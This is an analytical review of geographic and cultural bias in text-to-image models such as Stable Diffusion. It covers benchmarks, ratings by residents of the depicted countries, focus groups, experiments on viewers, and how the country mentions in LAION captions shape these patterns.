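FLUX.1 ranks last overall for diversity because nearly all its objects look new. Its diversity score for maintenance was 0.15, with an average rating of 4.73 out of 5. Its objects and backgrounds vary slightly more than those of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Diversity declines more steadily across the Stable Diffusion versions, although Stability AI promised more varied results in version 3.5.

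*BiasIG* reports that "explicit bias" is lower in more advanced models, which seems to contradict this. The term means failure to show the sex, race or age that the prompt asks for, such as drawing a man for "a female construction worker". The score is the share of images that match the request. It doesn't cover nationality, clothes or scenery, so a model could draw a Black woman every time someone asks for one and still put her in front of a hut.

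The benchmark separately measures "implicit bias", which is how far the mix of people differs from real-world statistics when the prompt doesn't specify their sex, race or age. Higher scores mean less bias, and the lowest possible score is 50. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 86.6 and SDXL 89.3. PixArt-Σ, a model from another developer, was best at following explicit requests but had the worst implicit score, 82.4, so the two abilities are evidently separate. Even when asked explicitly, the models failed to draw an East Asian husband with a White wife, though they could draw a White husband with an East Asian wife.

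*BiasIG* and GeoDiv have no models in common, so their results can't be combined into a single trend. Newer models also aren't always less biased. In *BiasIG*, three faster versions of SDXL, all released after the original, scored between 85.8 and 87.8 for implicit bias, which was worse than the original's score.

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, without naming any nationality. Software classified 56.7% of the people as White in version 1.5, 57.1% in version 2.1, 60.7% in SDXL and 62.0% in version 3. The share of men rose from 77.0% in version 1.5 to 81.0% in SDXL, then fell to 70.1% in version 3. The rise in White faces is less certain than the changes in gender balance, because the researchers checked the software's gender labels by eye on 50 images but did not check its race labels.

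*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that its bias measures improved marginally from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 3.5. It covered 103 models and found that bias had increased in those that developers had adapted for art and animation. None of these studies shows a large, general improvement across versions. They suggest that a model can get better in one respect, such as the condition of the houses it depicts, while getting worse in another, such as their variety.

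### The American default in models from 2024 and 2025

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested whether the American default persisted in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell, HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1. Its prompts, such as "House in Kenya, photorealistic", covered 36 subjects in six countries. Other versions of the prompts added "traditional" or "modern", or left out the country. The study grouped similar images and compared how each country's images were distributed among the groups, on a scale where 1 means an identical distribution.

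Images from prompts that named no country were most similar to those for the United States, with a score of 0.892. Images for two pairs of neighbouring or culturally related countries were about as similar to each other, with scores of 0.888 for China and Korea and 0.864 for Kenya and Nigeria.

In all five models, images with no country specified and images for the United States leaned towards the modern versions. Houses and landmarks often leaned that way in these two groups, but usually leaned towards the traditional versions for other countries. The differences are small. On a scale where negative values mean modern, the average lean in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was −0.07 with no country, −0.06 for the United States, and between −0.03 and 0.03 for the other countries. The study used CLIP for these comparisons and a question-answering model only for edited images.

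In that second experiment, the researchers asked models to edit an image five times in a row so that it represented a given country. Seventeen experts rated images of their own countries, and their ratings fell sharply for most models as the edits accumulated. CLIP's score for how well the image matched the prompt hardly changed. The question-answering model detected the decline, but its agreement with the experts varied widely. For the unedited images, it agreed with them on the best of four pictures between 24.5% and 77.1% of the time, depending on the country and model, compared with 25% for a random choice.

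Zhao and Liu (2025), in *Visual Orientalism in the AI Era*, used four vision-language models to count political symbols, such as flags, and cultural symbols, such as ethnic clothing, in 396 images. GPT-Image-1, Midjourney and NanoBanana generated the images from prompts like "women in China", covering 12 countries. They conclude that only the United States and Britain were represented politically, while the other ten, including France and Germany, appeared mainly through cultural symbols. The sample has just one image for each combination of country, subject and image model, so it is better suited to finding broad patterns than to supporting claims about any one prompt.

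Zhao and Liu call this pattern "English-language centrism" and attribute it to English training data and the dominance of companies in English-speaking countries. Australia counts against this explanation because it is English-speaking but was not in the study's favoured group. Qwen-Image counts against the part about companies because its default also leaned towards the United States, though it was developed by Alibaba, a Chinese company. However, both studies used English prompts, so they can't rule out that the prompt language produces part of the American default.

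## What residents of the depicted countries say

Counting the dirt roads in a set of images doesn't show whether the images look right to people who live in the country depicted. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries how closely generated images resembled their own surroundings. (Abhipsa Basu, the first author, also led the later GeoDiv study.) Naming the country usually made the images look more like home, which suggests that a country's name does more than distort an image.

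### Ratings from 27 countries

Each participant rated 80 images from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, without knowing which model had made each one. They scored how closely the images resembled their own surroundings, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). The images showed ten common things: a city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. Half came from prompts that named no country, such as "high definition image of a house", and half from prompts that named the participant's own country, such as "high definition image of a typical house in Japan".

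| Raters' country | Stable Diffusion, no country | Stable Diffusion, country named | DALL-E 2, no country | DALL-E 2, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.24 | 3.56 |
| India | 3.03 | 3.48 | 3.44 | 4.00 |
| South Africa | 2.78 | 3.02 | 2.70 | 3.49 |
| Mexico | 2.45 | 3.49 | 2.74 | 4.18 |
| Chile | 2.04 | 2.62 | 2.26 | 3.62 |
| Greece | 1.97 | 3.22 | 1.92 | 3.65 |
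| Japan | 1.94 | 3.13 | 1.97 | 3.97 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.44 | 3.19 | 2.34 | 3.78 |

Naming the country raised Stable Diffusion's score in all 27 countries. The gain was largest in Greece (1.25 points) and smallest in the United States (0.05), which fits the North American default that Bianchi and colleagues found. Raters in the United States and Canada also scored DALL-E 2's default houses far higher (3.95) than raters elsewhere did (2.09).

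An image can become more realistic and more stereotyped at the same time. If the default kitchen looks American, a clichéd Japanese kitchen may still be closer to real kitchens in Osaka. Participants rated only the likeness, so their scores can't show how many clichés the images contained. Stable Diffusion's average of 3.19 is barely above the middle of the scale, so the images could still contain many errors. The prompts asked for objects and places, so the results provide little evidence about how the word "Mexican" changes a person's clothes.

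Three features of the design make the size of the gain uncertain. The most obvious is that one of the ten items is a flag, and no default flag can suit all 27 countries. If naming the country raised the flag's score from 1 to 5, the ten-item average would rise by 0.4, which is more than half of Stable Diffusion's gain.

Only the prompts that named a country included the word "typical", so the two sets of prompts differed in more than the country name. The word may have steered the models away from palaces and tourist sights, or towards clichés, and few users would include it in a prompt. The images generated with a country name also scored higher for realism (3.38 against 3.09 in Stable Diffusion), and participants said that realism had moderately affected their ratings.

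Raters from the same country agreed more about some objects than others. On average, 81% of a country's raters chose the most popular score for flags, but only 41% did so for kitchens. With about 20 raters per country, the most popular of five scores would get roughly 30% by chance, rather than the 20% that Basu and colleagues expect from random answers. The agreement on kitchens is therefore fairly weak, which isn't surprising, since kitchens vary a lot within a country.

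The researchers also tested whether CLIP could replace the participants, by having it score how well each image matched a prompt that named the country. In 52.4% of image pairs, CLIP gave the higher score to the image that residents had rated higher, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The similarity audits of people and clothing used CLIP differently, to compare images with images, but those scores don't show whether a picture looks right to residents either.

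### Income, population and India's high scores

The scores for images without a country did not correlate with income per person (−0.03). India was the poorest country in the sample, yet its average across both models was 3.24, close to the 3.35 for the United States. Finland and Japan are rich but scored about 2, so the default images don't simply resemble rich countries.

The sample can't show how well the images resemble very poor countries. The researchers tried to recruit people in 88 countries, but they got only three responses from Kenya, two each from Nigeria and Bangladesh, and none from Ethiopia or Egypt. South Africa was the only African country with enough raters. Most of the countries used in the best-known examples of broken cars and run-down houses are therefore missing from the results.

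Scores rose with population (a correlation of 0.64). The researchers suggest that the training data may contain many images from residents of populous countries. But the correlation depends heavily on India and the United States, which have the largest populations in the sample and the highest scores. Japan has the fifth-largest population but the second-lowest score.

Generous marking by Indian raters can't fully explain India's result. They gave Stable Diffusion's images of India about the same score as Mexican raters gave its images of Mexico (3.48 and 3.49), but they rated the default images much higher than Mexican raters did (3.03 against 2.45). The result may also reflect who does paid online surveys, since these people may be more likely than Indians in general to live in modern, urban surroundings, and a villager in Bihar might have rated the default kitchen very differently.

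### Complaints from South Asia

Scores don't show what looks wrong in an image, so for *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and eight from Bangladesh. Seventeen of the 36 were academics and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. The researchers turned the participants' suggestions into 120 prompts and ran each one on two of four models, including Stable Diffusion. Each participant then discussed four images from each of four or five prompts.

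The models sometimes failed to depict the subject at all. They could imitate Monet but not famous South Asian painters. The prompt "Heer Ranjha", the title of a Punjabi love story about a rural couple, produced a man dressed like a king and no woman.

Other images showed the wrong culture. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants thought that "South Asian family" produced families in Indian-looking clothes, and images for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text. Images of India tended to show the culture of upper-caste northerners. Some pictures of people eating street food in Lahore showed white people. A model can therefore misrepresent a nationality by showing a more prominent neighbour's culture, as well as by exaggerating the country's own features.

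The participants also recognized stereotypes from film and television. For the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", one Pakistani hoped for markets, old frescoes and carved woodwork, but got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws". In images of a political protest in Pakistan, every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long shirt and loose trousers), though Western clothes are common there. One Indian also objected to the dirt in images of Adivasi (Indigenous) villages, because real ones are very clean even where people are poor.

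Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who all spoke English, may mostly represent urban and upper-class South Asians. Someone from a poorer part of Peshawar might have found the dusty street familiar. The study is good evidence of what these participants noticed and objected to, but it wasn't designed to measure how often the models make such mistakes.

The term exoticism comes from a study of Indian users, and later researchers tested it with similarity scores. For *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (2024), Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues held five focus groups with 25 people who identified as Indian. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 during the sessions, so participants could try another prompt if they disliked an image.

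The participants thought the women in the images for "Indian woman" were villagers. This didn't bother them much, since about 69% of Indians lived in rural areas at the 2011 census. They objected when "Indian woman from South Bombay" produced similar women, because South Bombay is one of the most expensive districts in the country. "Indian people in Western attire" still produced mostly women in saris, and "Indian women in suits" produced only women in saris. In the images for "Indian people in America", the landscape and buildings still looked Indian.

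Ghosh and colleagues interpret all of these as a refusal to abandon the stereotype, but the cases differ. The model did respond to direct words for wealth. A "rich Indian family" wore large gold ornaments and finer saris, while a "poor" one wore dull clothes and frowned. The model may therefore not have associated South Bombay with money. A missing association is less likely to explain the saris, because "suits" did put the men in suit jackets, so the failed request for women in suits is better evidence of the stereotype's influence.

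The groups also noticed that images mixed regional cultures, which the researchers call cultural misappropriation. One plate combined breakfast dishes from different parts of India. Other images showed southern-looking saris draped in a northern style, and dancers in the poses of Odissi, a classical dance from eastern India, wearing the wrong headpieces. An auditor who checks only whether a woman is wearing a sari would miss these mixtures.

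Several participants blamed Western photographs of India in the training data. They were well placed to say that a headpiece was wrong, but had no special knowledge of why the model had drawn it. The groups included no Muslims and only one person from the north-east, so complaints that the images left out Muslims and north-easterners came mostly from other Indians.

### Seeing one's own nationality

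For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users in several countries. Each looked at 50 images from version 2.1 for each of two prompts that matched their own identity, such as "Person from Egypt" and "Woman from Egypt". A group missing from 50 images is less likely to be missing by chance than a group missing from four.

A Canadian man of Asian descent identified with nobody in either set. An Egyptian woman felt that the model depicted only the Egypt of the pharaohs. The safety filter had blacked out eight of the 50 images for "Woman from Venezuela" as sexual. When the Venezuelan participant learned why, she was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task.

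An Indian man living in a city accepted that most of the images would show rural people, but he had hoped to see one or two like himself. If the images had matched India's 2011 census, about 16 in 50 would have shown city dwellers. A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh found the images of Bangladeshi women fairly accurate, but she was still upset that none of them looked like her.

The Venezuelan participant also said that the women all had the same nose. Ghosh and colleagues treat similarity scores as confirmation, because each Venezuelan image's average similarity to the others was between 0.62 and 0.79. But the scores for the default "Person" images were higher, between 0.67 and 0.83, so the Venezuelan images were no more uniform by this measure, though they may well have looked alike.

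The researchers also asked 133 people online to choose 20 of the 50 "Person" images and rank them by how well they matched what they expected from that prompt. The image they most often placed near the top ranked only 40th for similarity to the rest of the set, while 39 people put the image ranked third for similarity in last place. So the images most typical of Stable Diffusion's "person" were often not what users had in mind. The rankings don't show why, and people could have ranked an image low for an oddly drawn face as easily as for an unexpected identity.

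### Accuracy, stereotype and offence

The Bangladeshi woman's reaction shows that accuracy and acceptability do not always go together. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) measured several such judgments separately. They generated 39 images for each of eight countries, using Google's Gemini instead of Stable Diffusion, of subjects such as breakfast, birthday parties and people in particular cities. For each country, one of the researchers and two or three other people from that country rated the images. They scored how well each image reflected reality, said whether it was stereotyped and whether it was demeaning, and reported how it made them feel.

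The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and found about half of those demeaning. The Ugandan and Swiss groups differed most. The Ugandans rated 60% of their country's images as demeaning. The images showed only rural areas and poorer people, even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. One evaluator said that a house "does not have to be a grass-thatched hut in 2025".

The Swiss evaluators found stereotypes in every image of their country but none that were demeaning. They explained that the images matched an idealized Switzerland that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists. A Ugandan evaluator worried that the images of Uganda would keep tourists away.

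The Swiss images weren't accurate either. Some showed lederhosen, the leather shorts associated with Bavaria in Germany. The only German-speaking Swiss evaluator gave one of these images the lowest score for coherence, while the two French speakers gave it 4 and 5 out of 5. An image can therefore be wrong and stereotyped without offending the people it depicts, some of whom may not notice the mistake.

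Evaluators have to judge accuracy by comparing images with the place, and the result can depend on whether they compare one image or a whole set. Most Ugandans live in rural areas, so a hut may be accurate in a single picture of Uganda but wrong for Kampala. A set of only huts would misrepresent the country even if each one were drawn correctly. An image can match a stereotype and still be accurate, because some stereotypes are partly true. Whether it offends depends on what it implies about people and on who is looking.

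Irish evaluators laughed at how often the family pictures included alcohol, but those who lived abroad minded the Guinness more than those in Ireland, because it reminded them of slights they had experienced. The researchers found no strong correlation between their three kinds of rating: accuracy and coherence, stereotypes and demeaning content, and satisfaction and emotion. An audit that measures only one of these therefore can't be used to infer the others. For example, an offensiveness rating given to a word, as in ViSAGe, can't reflect the difference between a Swiss cliché that attracts tourists and a Ugandan one that may deter them.

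Each country had only three or four evaluators, so the results don't represent national opinion. The Nigerian group classed just 3% of its images as demeaning, but its members hardly agreed with one another. Two men were satisfied with a picture that the only woman, who was the only one still living in Nigeria, found demeaning. The group's average agreement was −0.06, compared with 0.53 for the Pakistani group, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The Pakistani evaluators were all women in the same age range, so their closer agreement may reflect who took part more than any national consensus.

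### What the images do to viewers

Viewers may like images that residents of the depicted country reject. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people about prompts such as "a photo of a French person". The participants described or sketched what they expected, then looked at images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stability AI's Core service. They learned only at the end that the images were AI-generated. They often found stereotypical images closer to their expectations, but the study can't show whether earlier AI images had helped to form those expectations.

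Randomly assigning people to see different images can separate cause from effect. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) did this with native English speakers living in the United States in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. In one of their four experiments, participants looked at six pictures of Middle Eastern men. Some saw images from SDXL in which every man had a beard. Others saw images from a version the researchers had retrained to produce more varied faces. After describing each man's age, skin tone and facial hair, participants estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards. Another 135 people answered the same question without seeing pictures.

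The unmodified SDXL images raised the estimates above those of people who had seen no pictures, while the more varied images lowered them. The same happened in an experiment on Middle Eastern women and head coverings. Telling people that the images came from an artist instead of AI made no significant difference, so labelling images as AI-generated may not protect viewers from their influence. But participants who saw six White people in a profession such as chef or journalist didn't significantly raise their estimates of how many Americans in that profession are White.

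This is the most direct evidence that stereotyped images from a Stable Diffusion model can change what viewers believe about a group. But the participants gave their estimates just after answering questions about six beards, which drew their attention to the feature they were estimating. The experiments don't show whether the effect lasts. AlDahoul and colleagues count a higher estimate as more biased, but they compare the groups' estimates with one another, not with the real share of men who have beards. A higher estimate also doesn't necessarily mean a worse opinion of Middle Eastern men. The experiments concerned a region, so the effect of images of a single nationality remains untested.

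Related experiments have dealt with other subjects. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* exposed participants to Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of financial managers, 85% of whom were White men. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people who had seen AI-generated faces rated photographs of real candidates lower than people who had seen real faces did. Retouched photographs had no such effect. Exposure to generated images can therefore affect how people judge real individuals as well as their estimates of percentages, though this experiment doesn't show that nationality stereotypes work the same way.

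AlDahoul and colleagues argue that narrow depictions could damage self-esteem and a sense of belonging. They cite social comparison theory, which holds that people evaluate themselves by comparing themselves with others. They also cite research on stereotype threat, the idea that awareness of a negative stereotype can impair a person's performance. Both effects are plausible, but the experiments measured neither. Participants estimated the characteristics of other people, and nobody tested how the images affected Middle Eastern viewers.

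In the interviews and focus groups, people who had just seen their own nationality depicted expressed anger and sadness, but there was no later follow-up. Some participants also described long-term fears. One Bangladeshi worried that children growing up abroad would lose their cultural identity. A Ugandan evaluator's fear of lost tourism is also a prediction, and the study collected no data on whether such images discourage visitors.

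## Comparing generated images with training data and real-world statistics

Residents' judgments that an image of their country looks wrong don't show whether Stable Diffusion distorted its training data or reproduced it faithfully. To find out, researchers look for amplification, which means that the generated images are more skewed than some baseline. The baseline can be real-world statistics, such as the share of American software developers who are White, every training image whose caption contains a keyword like "developer", or the smaller group of training images whose captions resemble the prompt. The same generated images can show strong amplification against one baseline and none against another.

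### The real world as a baseline

Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten occupations, using prompts like "A photo of the face of a software developer". They classified 99% of the generated software developers as White, whereas 56% of American software developers identified as White in 2021, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

The researchers classified the images using the Chicago Face Dataset, which contains photographs of people who stated their own race and gender. As in their test of household objects, they averaged the CLIP vectors for each group (White, Black and Asian people) and assigned each generated image to the closest average. A developer who looked Mexican or Iranian was therefore classified as White, Black or Asian. Running the method on photographs of real developers would show how much of the gap comes from the classifier. Luccioni and colleagues,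 who used BLIP and studied other occupations, found a much smaller gap for Black workers in version 1.4.

The gap between the images and real-world statistics also depends on which country's statistics are used. Bianchi and colleagues say they used American statistics partly because the training data was put together in the United States. A worldwide baseline would include developers in India and China and make the gap wider.

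In one of their results, the model reversed a real pattern instead of exaggerating it. In American statistics, cooks are more likely than chefs to be White, but in the images most cooks were non-White and most chefs were White. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and the researchers argue that the model associates prestige with whiteness.

These prompts contain no identity descriptors, so the 99% figure measures whom the model draws by default and not how the word "Ethiopian" changes an image. Real-world figures for nationality prompts are harder to find because statistics offices don't record details such as the condition of the cars men pose with. The nearest substitutes are the estimated rate of turban-wearing in Iran and the GeoDE photographs of objects in different countries.

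Even a perfect comparison with real-world statistics wouldn't identify the cause of a disparity. If 99% of the developers in the training images were White, a model that copied its data exactly would also generate White developers 99% of the time.

### Engineers and mechanics in the training data

Seshadri and colleagues compared gender in generated images and training images for 62 occupations. They generated 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A portrait photo of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work". For each occupation, they also randomly selected 500 training images whose captions contained the occupation's name. They kept images with a single face, used CLIP to classify the person as a man or a woman, and discarded images where CLIP's confidence was below 90%.

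Their measure of amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. Each term gives the distance from an even split, so A is positive when the generated images are further from 50% than the training images. The average across occupations leaves out those that lean towards men in one set and towards women in the other.

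For engineers, 10% of the generated images and 25% of the training images showed women, so the amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points. But women made up 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions indicated the person's gender, and 10% in those whose captions didn't. The prompt doesn't indicate gender, and compared with training captions that also leave it out, the amplification is |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0.

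People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, so the gender balance differs between images whose captions indicate gender and images whose captions don't. In the training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics had captions that indicated gender, compared with 30% of the images of male mechanics. At those rates, if 20 of 100 mechanics in the training images are women, removing the images with gendered captions leaves about 6 women and 56 men, and the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%. A model that learned "mechanic" from captions without gender words would draw about 10% women, and a researcher who compared its images with the full training set would conclude that the model had amplified the imbalance.

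Leaving out these captions reduced the average amplification by about a third. The researchers also tried keeping only the 500 captions per occupation that were closest to the prompt in wording and meaning, and then combined the two restrictions:

| Training captions used for comparison | Version 1.4 (points) | Version 1.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
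| Without gender indicators | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest to the prompt, without gender indicators | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About a third of the original gap remained in version 1.4, and its size depended on the prompt. The gap was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", which is not significantly different from zero, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". The wording can also change which gender is in the majority. Most of the attorneys in portrait photos were men, while most of those "at work" were women.

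The remaining gap could come from other differences between captions and prompts, from the CLIP text encoder, or from the generation process, including guidance. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't isolate the text encoder's contribution because OpenAI never published the encoder's training data.

### Training captions as prompts

The researchers also removed the mismatch by using the training captions themselves as prompts. They generated ten images for each caption, and the average amplification fell to 0.68 points.

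That figure understates the amplification, because many of the captions indicate the person's gender, and the model then drew that gender 98.41% of the time. Captions that didn't indicate gender are a fairer test, and for those the amplification was 2.05 points, still only a sixth of the original figure. The authors acknowledge that this is a lower bound, since few users write prompts that read like web captions. A model may also partly reproduce training images when prompted with their exact captions.

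The study attributes much of the skew to the training data rather than the model, and specifically to how people wrote the captions. This explanation doesn't change the result for a user who types "engineer" and gets one woman in ten.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* also found a close link between training data and generated images. Its researchers labelled the perceived gender of people throughout LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller LAION release, and generated images for 3,710 words such as "sailor" and "homeowner". Across the words common enough to analyse, the share of women in the training images explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women in images from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4.

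The model could still have amplified imbalances a lot. If it pushed every occupation's share twice as far from 50%, the training data would still predict the generated shares perfectly. The researchers suspect that the model does push shares towards the extremes. They also found that for many words, women were the majority in the training data but men were the majority in the generated images. They tried the same analysis for race and ethnicity, but it was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

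### Why the gender result doesn't carry over to nationality

In the gender study, the prompt left out the marker (the word that indicates the group), so the fair comparison was with training captions that also left it out. A nationality prompt contains the marker, so it should be compared with captions that contain it too. For "an Ethiopian man with his car", excluding captions that say "Ethiopian" would remove the relevant evidence.

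The closest parallel in the gender study is the captions that named a gender, for which the model nearly always generated a person of that gender. Nationality words also change the man in Stable Diffusion's images. The problem is that his clothes, car and background change too, and the gender study didn't examine these.

The formula doesn't transfer either, because it treats 50% as the neutral point. Dehdashtian and colleagues found turbans in 27.3% of Stable Diffusion 2's images of Iranians and estimated the real-life share at 0.2%. If the share in the training data were also 0.2%, the formula would give |27.3 − 50| − |0.2 − 50| = −27.1. By this measure, the model would have greatly reduced the bias, even though it had made turbans more than a hundred times as common. A simple difference between the two percentages, as in their stereotype score, works better for features like this.

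The finding about mechanics suggests the hypothesis that people mention a nationality mainly when their readers can't take it for granted. Someone selling a car in Addis Ababa has no reason to call it Ethiopian, but a travel writer, news agency or charity addressing readers abroad does have a reason to use the word. If this is right, training images with "Ethiopian" in the caption would overrepresent hardship, ceremony and traditional dress compared with both life in Ethiopia and the other training images from there.

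Stable Diffusion could then reproduce its captioned training images faithfully and still misrepresent the country. Its output would show no amplification when compared with training images whose captions resemble the prompt, but a great deal when compared with real-world statistics. The hypothesis would also help explain why flags appeared when Naik and Nushi used adjectives like "Ethiopian" in their prompts, because a flag is one of the few things whose caption nearly always needs a nationality.

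Whether captions really work this way depends on what is in LAION.

### How LAION collected its captions

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from images with alt-text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Browsers display alt-text when an image fails to load, and screen readers speak it aloud for blind users. Website owners also write it for search engines, so it may name a product or a town and leave out most of what the picture shows.

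The researchers then used CLIP to compare each image with its text. They dropped English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the original 50 billion and left 5.85 billion. Stable Diffusion's developers mainly used the English pairs from this set and subsets chosen for high resolution or attractive appearance.

Filtering with CLIP can carry CLIP's own associations into the dataset. If CLIP associates "African house" with huts, it will score a photograph of a villa in Nairobi with that caption lower than a photograph of a hut, so the villa is more likely to fall below the threshold. In the *LAION-5B* datasheet, a standard questionnaire about the dataset, the LAION team acknowledges that filtering may amplify biases in CLIP and on the web. The team didn't save the raw data, so comparing the rejected pairs with the accepted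 ones would require going back to Common Crawl.

The questionnaire also asks whether the sample is representative, for example in its geographic coverage. The team answered with the number of pairs it selected and didn't mention geography.

### Which countries the captions name

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) supplied much of the missing information in *Where Do Images Come From?*. They used Re-LAION, a safer re-release of LAION-5B, and chose 20 common subjects, including houses, cars, roads, kitchens and flags. For each subject, they took up to a million English captions containing the word. They used Google's Gemini to find any place names in the captions and, with the help of a geographical database, to identify the countries. A separate classifier removed images that didn't show the subject.

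Of the captions that named a place, 42.8% named one in North America, 30.8% in Europe, 16.7% in Asia, 4.4% in Oceania, 3.7% in Africa and 1.6% in South America. Fifteen countries accounted for 77.2% of these captions. A country's share correlated strongly with the total size of its economy (0.84) but only weakly with its population (0.26).

The researchers also compared the data with real-world statistics, counting a country as underrepresented if its share of the captions was less than two-thirds of its real-world share. Based on vehicle ownership figures, 47.1% of countries were underrepresented in car images and 21.1% were overrepresented. Across the eight subjects with usable statistics, the United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

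Caption language accounts for part of this. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%. The web therefore has many more photographs of South America than appear in the English data, but most of their captions are in a language that contributed little to Stable Diffusion's training. This fits the caption hypothesis, because Peruvians writing for other Peruvians usually write in Spanish, so a larger share of the English captions is written for outsiders.

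*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) profiled other collections of captioned images and also found that the United States ranked first in most of them, with 13.55% to 21.18% of the captions that could be matched to a country. In CC12M, Iceland ranked first with 10.24%. The researchers suspect that the collection method or clusters of repeated content caused this. Basu and colleagues also analysed CC12M and found the United States and Britain at the top. The difference shows how much these rankings depend on which captions researchers select.

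Whether a model learns a stereotype of a country can depend on how varied the training images are, as well as how many there are. A model could learn a cliché about Ethiopia from millions of identical photographs and avoid it with a few thousand varied ones. In Re-LAION, countries with more images also tended to have more varied ones, but the correlation was moderate, averaging 0.54. For example, Mexico's 274 images of roads were more varied than Norway's 715.

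### What the captions talk about

Basu and colleagues investigated that exception by comparing the words in the captions. The Norwegian road captions were mostly about mountains, scenery and bridges, while the Mexican ones often mentioned police, the state and migrants. An English-speaking reader would see Norwegian roads on travel sites but Mexican roads in the news. This is the most direct support for the caption hypothesis, but it covers only one subject in two countries.

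Their figures also show that captions often omit the location. In Re-LAION, 66.8% of car captions and 83.0% of kitchen captions gave none, compared with 19.8% for flags and 16.8% for hotels. Most car and kitchen images in the data therefore give the model no explicit information about any country. The minority captioned with a place name strongly influence how "Ethiopian" changes a generated car, and they may not be typical.

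Basu and colleagues print examples from the training data, including pictures captioned "Car on Rent in Vadodara with Driver" and "Four Bedroom House In Ntinda For Rent". Vadodara is a city in India and Ntinda is a suburb of Kampala, so the data includes ordinary local advertisements as well as travel, news and charity pictures. But neither caption contains the word "India" or "Uganda". Unless the text encoder has learned that Ntinda is in Uganda, the picture of the house will do little to change what the model draws for "a Ugandan man with his house".

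*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* searched the dataset's captions for the names of countries, but not cities or regions. China came first, with 1.78 million images, followed by France and then the United States. The United States led in Re-LAION, where Basu and colleagues counted cities and states as well as countries. This may be because captions for American pictures often say "Ohio" or "Brooklyn" without naming the country. However, the two studies used different captions, and some mentions of China may refer to porcelain or to where a product was made. Only 23% of the images matched to China showed a person, compared with 36% for the United States.

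The same study provides some evidence about how the images portray different groups. Software labeled the perceived race or ethnicity of about 200 million people in the images, and a vision-language model described each person. The topics most distinctive of each group included firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, poverty and hunger for Black women, and pregnancy and flowers for White women.

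The first two resemble the soldiers and malnourished people that Bianchi and colleagues got for "an Iraqi man" and "an Ethiopian man". A topic can be distinctive without being common. Most pictures of Black women in the data may have nothing to do with hunger, but hunger is still distinctive if it comes up more often with them than with other people. That may be enough to affect the generated images, because guidance strengthens whatever distinguishes a caption's pictures from others.

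Captions with crime-related words showed a similar pattern. People perceived as Middle Eastern appeared with them 206% more often than their share of the data would predict, people perceived as Black 51% more often, and people perceived as White 22% less often. Crime-related words suggest news stories, the kind of source the hypothesis predicts.

But these labels describe appearance, so they can't distinguish an Iraqi from an Egyptian or an Ethiopian from an American. They are also uncertain. Two people who labelled the same sample agreed only moderately with the software (a kappa of 0.64) and hardly more with each other (0.65). The software learned from images whose captions contained terms related to each group, so it may rely partly on clothes and settings. If it tends to label a man in desert camouflage as Middle Eastern, some of the link between that label and the military comes from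 the labelling itself.

### Earlier audits and the LAION team's position

Abeba Birhane and colleagues began examining LAION in 2021, before Stable Diffusion existed. According to *Crawl the Web, Absorb the Bias*, a DeepLearning.AI article, a search of LAION-400M for "terrorist" returned Middle Eastern men but nobody in Ku Klux Klan clothing. LAION's search tool ranks images by CLIP similarity to the query. If the researchers used it or a similar tool, the result reflects CLIP's associations as well as the contents of the dataset.

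They also showed that the CLIP filter let offensive pairs through. It gave a passing score to a portrait of a female astronaut with a caption that described her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. This kind of filter checks whether a caption resembles the picture, so an offensive caption can pass if the resemblance is close enough.

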